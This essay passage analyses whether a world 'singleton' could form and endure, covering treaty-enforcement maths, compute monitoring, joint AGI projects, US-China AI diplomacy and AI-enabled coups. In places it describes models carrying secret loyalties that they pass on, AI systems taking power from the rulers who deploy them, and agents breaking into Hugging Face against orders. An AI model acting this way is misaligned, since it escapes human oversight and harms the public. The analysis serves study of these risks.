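The political scientist Alexander Wendt would see the failure of 1946 as a delay. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he predicted that a world state, meaning a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised force, would emerge within perhaps 100 to 200 years.

Wendt thinks two pressures push the world toward a single order. Weapons keep getting more destructive, so separate states become worse at protecting their people. People and states also want others to recognize them as equals with rights, and they fight when they don't get that recognition. He expects the world to pass through several stages, each unstable because it leaves someone free to use force. States that respect each other's borders may still go to war. States that have given up war may not defend one another, and states that have promised to defend one another can withdraw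 the promise. He thinks this instability ends only when a common authority binds everyone.

This authority would be a singleton even without a president or a single army. Wendt allows states to keep their own forces and much of their independence, as long as a common body can direct a response to any threat and even great powers have to accept its decisions.

Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that Wendt's theory leaves too little room for choice, since leaders may find other ways to live together or decide against a world state. Another objection is that political communities define themselves against outsiders, and a world state would have none. Wendt had suggested that such a state could define itself against its own violent past.

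Even if anarchy can't last, it could end in catastrophe rather than a world state. Suppose that each year brings a 0.5 per cent chance of a world state and a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that rules one out. Anarchy will then almost certainly end eventually, but the chance that it ends in catastrophe is two in three. Wendt also has to explain why nuclear deterrence won't satisfy the demand for recognition, since countries that can destroy each other already have to treat each other with some respect without having to merge.

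### Restraint without a ruler

Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, agrees that nuclear weapons have left states unable to protect their people, but he also fears a world state. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people need protection both from war between equals and from a ruler above them. He uses the term "negarchy" for an order whose members restrain one another, so that none can easily attack the others and nobody at the centre can dominate them.

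His main example is the United States between its founding and the Civil War. The states kept their own militias, the federal army was tiny, and the constitution divided power among many offices. For nuclear weapons, the same principle would mean deep cuts and slow, jointly supervised procedures, so that no leader could launch an attack quickly or alone.

The American arrangement is also a warning, because after about seventy years it broke down over slavery, in a war that killed at least 600,000 people and left a much stronger central government. Restraint of this kind also depends heavily on rearmament being slow. Storing warheads far from missiles would achieve little if a government's factories could build new weapons overnight.

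Deudney's order would usually not be a singleton, because no agency could impose a settlement on its strongest members. But if the restraints became so reliable that no member could ever escape them, Bostrom might count the arrangement itself as a singleton, as he does a moral code that takes the place of a government.

### When does an agreement enforce itself?

Nobody can simply trust a rival's promise when power is shifting, which is the commitment problem. An agreement without a ruler has to make cheating a bad bet for every member. This takes three things. The others must detect a breach before it pays, they must be likely to respond effectively, and members must gain enough from staying in. A member has reason to comply if

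S > (1 − dr)V + drF

Here S is the value of staying in the agreement, V is the value of a successful breach, and F is the value a cheat is left with if the others stop it. The chance that the others detect the breach while they can still stop it is d, and r is the chance that they then stop it. The right-hand side is the expected value of cheating.

Suppose staying in the agreement is worth 100, a successful breach is worth 300 and a failed one 20. The other members need six months to organise a response, and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance each month of noticing a secret project. If the project takes a year to pay off, inspectors must notice it in the first six months to leave time for a response. The chance that they do is d = 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 per cent.

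| Time until a breach pays | Chance of an effective response (r) | Value of a successful breach (V) | Value of staying in (S) | What a cheat can expect | Does the agreement hold? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 12 months | 90% | 300 | 100 | 78 | Yes |
| 12 months | 50% | 300 | 100 | 176 | No |
| 12 months | 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 222 | No |
| 9 months | 90% | 300 | 100 | 134 | No |
| 9 months | 90% | 300 | 150 | 134 | Yes |
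| 3 months | 90% | 300 | 100 | 300 | No |

The agreement holds with Lilienthal's warning time of a year, but with Baruch's lowest estimate of three months, the breach succeeds before anyone can respond. Baruch wanted harsher punishment, which lowers F. Lowering F from 20 to −100 would save the agreement if the warning time were nine months, but not if it were three. A very harsh threat may also be less believable, which lowers r.

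How powers can respond to a broken treaty depends on how many there are. If two equal powers make a treaty and one breaks it, the other can only fight an equal or start an arms race of its own. With five equal powers, four can act against the fifth. If any four would reliably defeat a fifth that broke the treaty, the powers would together form an agency that can enforce decisions on even the strongest of them, and the agreement would amount to a singleton. If the four would only stop trading with the fifth, the order would still be multipolar.

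### Nanofactories with locks

Cheap production could make staying in an agreement very attractive. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed sharing the benefits of atomically precise manufacturing (APM) without sharing unrestricted machines. Under their plan, a single, closely guarded programme would develop the first nanofactory. An international administration would then supply restricted versions so cheaply that few people would want to look for alternatives.

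These nanofactories would make only approved products. Designers would combine tiny standard blocks instead of placing individual molecules. Since the administration would know what each block could do, software could approve most designs quickly. In *Three Systems of Action*, Phoenix and Treder argued that the administration would have to keep the world secure, keep trade fair and let people copy useful information freely. These tasks require conflicting habits, because the secrecy needed for security gets in the way of sharing information.

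Illegal copies are the first danger. If software alone stops a nanofactory from making another, someone who bypassed the restriction could make a million unrestricted machines in about 56 hours at Drexler's rate. Inspectors who needed weeks to notice would be too late, so d would be close to zero. A safer machine would be physically unable to make one of its own essential parts, which would come only from a guarded site. Someone who bypassed its software would then have one dangerous machine instead of a million. But a machine that can build almost anything might eventually build the tools for making the missing part, so this design would do little more than delay illegal copying.

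Other people could also develop a nanofactory. The physicist Herbert York, whom Wu quotes on the Soviet bomb, observed that doing something is always easier the second time, even for someone who knows only that it can be done. The approved machines would probably help rival researchers too, by giving them better microscopes and computers. Cheap goods would remove most households' reasons to try, but they wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted the weapons its restricted machines couldn't make, or a small group bent on destruction.

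The proposal begins with a monopoly, as Baruch's did. Whoever ran the first programme would be asking everyone else to trust it to hand control to an international body. If that body could keep unrestricted machines away from every government, it would be at least a thin singleton, however little it interfered with anything else.

### Counting chips instead of uranium

Inspectors could monitor AI development by counting chips, because training a leading model takes a great many specialised ones. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check how those chips have been used. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the owner would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and rerun parts of the training on computers that both sides trusted, to see whether the fingerprints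 matched the record. This would ease the problem that defeated inspection in 1946, because inspectors could check whether a rule was being followed without taking away a copy of the model.

Random checks of chips are good at detecting large secret projects. Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a banned training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one from the secret run. If the run needs only 1,000 chips, their chance falls to 26 per cent. Better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability, so inspectors would have to check more chips every year or the permitted size of a run would have to shrink. Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so they would also need to track chips from the factory onwards.

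Zaidi and Dafoe list other ways in which AI is harder to control than the early bomb. Private companies do most of the work, the technology is already in use around the world, and its dangers are less obvious than the destruction of a city. Additional nuclear weapons also add little to a country's security once it can reliably retaliate, but nobody can foresee a point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. V in the inequality may therefore keep growing, and an agreement that holds one year could fail the next.

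### One project for everyone

Governments could also build the most advanced AI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a secure international laboratory that would be the only one allowed to develop such systems. The plan resembles Lilienthal's Authority, except that the controlled resource would be computing power instead of uranium.

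The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which the nuclear powers move all their leading AI work to a single complex of data centres. Inspectors make sure nobody has a secret project elsewhere. The partners eventually create a superintelligence that aims to please all their governments, whose wishes then shape the rest of history.

The post calls this outcome multipolar because it defines "multipolar" as a world in which no nation gains a decisive strategic advantage before the end of the century. But it is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because the partners have one machine and one process for deciding what it does, and nobody outside can resist it.

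This changes how to read the author's forecast.

| What the leading project attempts | Chance that it attempts this | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does | Chance of this outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unipolar order | 2/3 | 1/4 | 17% |
| Multipolar order | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

The remaining 58 per cent is catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or loses control of its future. If joint projects account for half of the multipolar outcomes, the chance of a singleton under human control rises from 17 to 29 per cent, leaving only about 13 per cent for a true multipolar order. The post gives no estimate of this split.

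The author argues that a race for dominance is more dangerous than cooperation, mainly because racers cut corners on safety, but derives none of the fractions from data. Failed attempts at dominance account for 50 of the 58 percentage points in the author's estimated chance of catastrophe. If the leading project attempted a multipolar order two times out of three instead of one in three, that chance would fall to 42 per cent.

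### Treaties that machines enforce

In another of the post's stories, rivals deter one another by threatening sabotage until they sign a treaty, which AI systems then enforce. These systems might solve the commitment problem, because a government that grew stronger couldn't alter them to escape the treaty.

The two sides would first have to build the enforcer together, or each examine it well enough to rule out hidden loyalties. They would then give it access to their laboratories and factories. An AI inspector could study a rival's secrets, report only whether it had found a breach, and erase everything else. Finally, they might give it the means to act, such as a switch that shuts down a data centre or disables a weapon. Such a machine would raise both d and r in the inequality and shorten the six months that members need to organise a response.

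The order remains multipolar if the machine only reports breaches, but if it can also disarm either power without that power's consent, it is a singleton with a very narrow function.

The post assumes that such systems would be "verifiably-compliant", which is the hardest part to achieve. Nobody can yet examine an advanced AI and prove how it will behave in a new situation, and nobody had ordered the agents that broke into Hugging Face to do so. A false alarm would also be more dangerous if a machine responded immediately than if a committee debated it for a week. Countries might start by letting AI carry out inspections while deciding for themselves whether to respond, though this would bring back part of the commitment problem.

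### Where diplomacy stands

In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments described the agreement differently, with the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese statement calling it a dialogue on AI.

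The announcement left out most of what the channel would need to work. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it gave no starting date and didn't define which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He suggests they might do so when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

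A few days after the summit, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, has no legal force and binds no foreign government.

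In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected them to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. Later that month, after Trump and Xi met again in China, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentioned the agreement. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that he and Xi both want regulations. In the same week, his administration made it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced chips remotely.

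None of this yet meets the three conditions for an agreement that enforces itself. The incident channel could help prevent a war that starts with an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country may build, so there is no breach to detect or punish. The promise about military decisions sets a limit, but neither government has explained how the other could check it. McGuire thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe that it can catch up, and American policy still aims to stay ahead. In 1946, too, the two sides had different expectations about whether the leader would keep its lead.

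## Would a singleton last once formed?

A common authority, whether it came from a treaty or a victory, would have to survive its own officials, successors and subjects. No state has done so for very long. Taagepera found that large polities stayed above half their peak size for a median of 130 years, which corresponds to about a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling below it. At that rate, fewer than one in 200 would last a thousand years. But all those polities had neighbours and relied on people to carry out orders. A singleton on Earth would have no neighbours, and advanced AI might carry out its orders instead of people.

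### What has ended regimes before

| Cause | Past example | Would a world authority still face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign defeat | The Allies destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945 | No, unless a distant colony grew into a rival |
| Popular revolt | Strikes and crowds brought down the Shah of Iran in 1979 | Yes, but machines might not change sides as soldiers do |
| Split among insiders | Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 | Yes, as long as rulers depend on other people |
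| Succession | Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms led to the end of Communist rule | Yes, unless rulers stop ageing or a machine rules |
| Economic failure | The French crown ran out of money before the revolution of 1789 | Yes, but no richer rival could exploit it |
| Change of belief | Many East European Communists had lost faith in their system by 1989 | Yes, but nobody could point to a better-run country |

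Foreign defeat is one of the rarest ways for individual rulers to lose power. In *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, Milan Svolik (2009) counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally in the decades after the Second World War. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, popular uprisings about a tenth and foreign intervention about a twentieth. A world dictator would therefore still face most of the dangers that dictators face now.

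A singleton could survive the fall of its ruler, though, just as the Soviet Union carried on under a new leader after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him. A singleton could change its leaders, and even its goals, many times. It ends only when its authority breaks up among powers that can defy one another, as happened when the Soviet Union split into fifteen countries in 1991.

### Why totalitarian states were hard to sustain

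The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst kind of singleton, a totalitarian one, in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian states try to remake human nature through an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. The main ones were short-lived, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky.

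He starts from George Orwell's list of ways a ruling group can fall: foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt against bad government, a discontented middle group grows strong enough to replace it, or it loses confidence in itself. Conquest explains the fall of Nazi Germany, where Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and his generals would have preferred a less aggressive policy. Bad government explains much less than people assume. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

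In Caplan's account, Communist totalitarianism ended because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth for it. Khrushchev released most Soviet slave labourers and let people criticise Stalin, which demoralised the party. His successors stopped the criticism, but reliable veterans became harder to find as Stalin's generation aged, and in 1985 they appointed the 54-year-old Gorbachev. In China, Deng Xiaoping moved towards a market economy soon after Mao died in 1976.

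Caplan thinks the new leaders softened largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and senior officials were especially likely to see this firsthand. A regime could shield its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then learn nothing from abroad and fall dangerously far behind. A totalitarian world government could stagnate safely, because it would have no competitors and its leaders would see no freer country to compare it with.

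This is a plausible reading of three cases, but three cases can't establish much. Caplan himself says the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they count as roughly one observation. China also fits his argument only in part, since the outside world led Mao's party to give up totalitarian rule but not power.

A world regime would also lack foreign enemies, which Orwell thought help totalitarian states keep up their fervour. In *1984*, three such states prop one another up by fighting forever. When Econlib (2005) published Caplan's summary of his argument, one reader, Herb Kahler, pointed out that a would-be world despot would have no external enemy to justify emergency powers. Another reader, Tim Worstall, thought ancient Egypt showed how long a state can last without outside pressure. Egyptian kingship did last for most of three thousand years, but central rule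 collapsed several times and had to be rebuilt. The system was stable in a sense, although individual rulers could still lose power.

### What technology might change

Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last much longer. Jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid, and the main danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. Technologies that dealt with succession would matter more. Brain scans might expose the sceptics, and genetic screening might keep independent-minded people out of the leadership. If medicine could stop ageing, succession might rarely arise. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if doctors could have kept them in peak health.

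That last claim seems too strong. Life extension removes one cause of failure but leaves the ruler exposed to the others for longer. A ruler who never aged would still have ambitious colleagues, for example, and over a few centuries one of them might seize power.

Caplan put a 5 per cent chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting for a thousand more. He would raise this to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one and lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number didn't fall at all. These figures fit badly with his view that a world government is likely to emerge over a few centuries. If the chance of that were even 50 per cent, his 25 per cent figure would imply an overall risk of at least 12.5 per cent. To get an overall risk of 5 per cent, he would have to put the chance of a world government at 20 per cent or less.

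Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's separate states do. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically but would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian, and by then no free country would be left outside it. They disagree about whether a good constitution can last without outside help.

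### Goals that never change

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of goals without losing information, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

Preserving a singleton's goals is the easy part of making it last. Computers can compare copies of a file and repair the damaged ones, whereas people forget, die and reinterpret what their predecessors told them. If an authority keeps eleven copies, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being damaged in a year, the chance that a majority are damaged before the yearly repair is less than one in two billion. The copies could be on different continents or planets, so if a disaster destroyed some, the authority could rebuild from the others.

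But a written statement is never complete. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, and judges still disagree about what the words cover. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could store whole minds as well as documents. If software copies of the founders existed, the institution could restart them and ask what they had meant. It could then reset each copy to its original state so that the copies' views wouldn't gradually change.

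The institution would then need AI systems that carry out the goals faithfully and prevent anyone from overturning them. These systems wouldn't age, and new ones could be exact copies of the old, which would remove the succession problem that troubled Stalin's heirs. If the institution had overwhelming military and economic power, the remaining threats would be natural disasters, faults in its own systems and perhaps aliens.

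The argument so far is about feasibility. Finnveden and his co-authors assume that people can build AGI and, with enough investment, make it do what an institution intends. Their strongest claim also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create the institution and given it the means to defend itself, but they don't argue that this is likely. Governments might never agree on one set of goals, or might agree but prefer to let their descendants choose again. The goals could also be modest, such as preventing war and protecting elections, in which case much of life could keep changing under the same permanent rule.

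### Rulers who need nobody

A lasting order could begin without an agreement among most of the world. Tyrants have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army later buys, and the model could pass that loyalty on to the successors it helps design. A small group with sole use of the most capable AI would also have the equivalent of a vast staff of planners, hackers and propagandists, while everyone else would have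 to rely on people for that work.

The same systems could keep such a group in power. Insiders removed two-thirds of the dictators Svolik studied, and a ruler served by loyal machines would have far fewer insiders to fear. Popular revolt would also be less dangerous, because a general strike achieves little when machines do the work. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers the related danger that human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk and thinks AI might instead create abundance and unprecedented freedom.

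Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree that AI must not help anyone seize power illegally, and to train systems to refuse. Independent experts would examine models for hidden loyalties. Several institutions would share access to the strongest systems so that a legislature or court could check a president. No single official would command a large share of the military's robots. These safeguards must be adopted early, because a ruler who already controlled the machines could order new ones built without the safeguards. A world authority that adopted them from the start would be harder to take over, and so more likely to last.

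A ruler who relies on AI also risks losing power to it. A comment on the forum post about *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI systems had aims of their own, they could use the seizure to take power for themselves. The singleton might then last, but under their control instead of the ruler's.

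### How long is long?

If the chance of collapse is p each year and never changes, the chance that an order survives for t years is

S = (1 − p)^t

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost certainly not |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A government with a 1 per cent yearly risk of collapse would seem stable to most people living under it, but it would probably not last a century. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in ten million.

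Removing the best-known causes of failure isn't enough to reach such figures. Suppose a regime's yearly risk of falling is 1 per cent from foreign defeat, 1 per cent from succession, 0.5 per cent from coups, 0.3 per cent from revolt and 0.2 per cent from all other causes. Its total risk is about 3 per cent, which gives it an even chance of lasting 23 years. Without foreign enemies this rises to 34 years, and without succession crises as well, to 69. If technology then eliminated coups and revolts, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 350 years. To improve on that, it would have to reduce the remaining risks, including some that nobody has thought of.

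The same problem affects the eleven copies of the goals. Their one-in-two-billion risk assumes that they fail independently. If a faulty software update had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of corrupting all of them, the order's annual risk would be back at 0.01 per cent however many copies it kept.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk of collapse makes a singleton more likely to last than the average risk suggests. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is 18 per cent, almost all of it from the case where the risk is lower. A singleton known to have the average risk, about 0.5 per cent, would have practically no chance of lasting that long. If the singleton were still standing after 500 years, an observer could be over 99 per cent sure that it had the lower risk. So even someone who thinks a permanent singleton unlikely shouldn't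 put the chance at zero just because all past states fell.

### Reasons for doubt

The founders might specify the wrong goals. An authority designed never to change would then preserve the mistake, unless it also had a safe way to correct itself. But a later faction could exploit any procedure for changing the goals, so designers would have to balance permanence against the ability to correct mistakes.

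Storing the founders' minds only partly avoids this. Copies restarted after 10,000 years would know nothing about the world they were ruling on and couldn't understand the questions put to them. Their successors could educate them first, but whoever chose the lessons could influence the answers. The founders might also have disagreed with each other from the start.

The machines that enforce a singleton's goals could divide into factions. A system guarding Asia might come to judge some matters differently from one guarding Europe. Some systems might also join forces against orders, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Resetting them often would limit such drift, but would also erase what they had learned about new threats.

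Robin Hanson has raised a different doubt, that large systems tend to rot. Software becomes harder to change as programmers add patches, and old companies and empires accumulate rules and interests that block reform. Younger competitors usually replace them. A world government would have no competitors, so its faults could build up with nothing to replace it.

Caplan draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lack of competition, because a regime with no rivals can survive even if it is badly run. Both could be right for a while. A decaying government can survive as long as nobody can replace it, but decay makes it more likely that a province or faction eventually will. Caplan also points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, so their rulers may be caught by surprise. Stalin even ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI advisers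 might report more honestly than frightened officials, unless their makers had trained them to please the ruler.

### Control at the speed of light

Distance limits any central authority because no order can travel faster than light, but this hardly matters within the solar system. A signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, while European empires governed colonies that were months away by ship.

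Colonies around other stars would be much harder to govern. If a colony ten light years away rebels, the centre won't know for ten years, and ships travelling at half the speed of light will take another twenty to arrive. A colony whose industry doubled every year could grow a billionfold in those thirty years, if it had the materials. The centre would therefore have to send loyal enforcers with the first colonists.

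*AGI and Lock-in* makes it more plausible that a singleton could last across many colonies, because each colony could carry its own copy of the singleton's goals and of the machines that protect them. But each colony also adds a risk that part of the singleton breaks away. If 1,000 colonies each have a 0.01 per cent chance of breaking away in a given year, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 per cent. Each colony's yearly risk would have to be below about one in 14 million for the singleton to have an even chance of keeping all 1,000 for 10,000 years.

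A singleton might survive the loss of one colony if neighbouring colonies could contain the rebels. But if defence is easier at such distances, the rebels might stay independent, and the civilisation would no longer be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The expansion of the universe would eventually cut the most distant settlements off from each other. No agency could then settle a dispute between them, so the singleton would end, but the goals it had locked in could persist in every settlement.

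### Would citizens with the same tools be a check?

Wide access could make a singleton less durable by giving its subjects some of the power its rulers have. People with capable AI could look for fraud in public accounts, examine the systems that govern them and organise faster than secret police could follow. Caplan's estimates depend heavily on access. He would lower his 5 per cent to 3 if genetic screening for personality became cheap and parents could use it freely, and raise it to 10 if governments regulated it extensively. He expects parents to want many different things for their children, while a government might want conformity.

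Whether a singleton would last depends on who controls the tools. If citizens received only the products of nanofactories, the authority could punish them by cutting off their supplies. Citizens with restricted nanofactories could do more for themselves, but the authority might be able to switch off every machine in a rebellious city. Open-weight AI models are harder to take away once people have copied them, and they would still help people understand what their rulers were doing. They would give much less protection against force if the authority ran the data centres and had a thousand times as many chips.

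Unrestricted nanofactories would be the most effective check on a singleton, so a singleton would be unlikely to allow them. Anyone who hid a single machine could use it to build an army before inspectors noticed. To avoid soon having rivals, the singleton would have to keep control of every nanofactory on Earth. Citizens might accept that if they shared the control, for example if shutting down a region's factories required the consent of an assembly elected there. The singleton's enforcers would then have to be built to obey the assembly if it refused, and citizens would need enough access to the enforcers' design to verify this.
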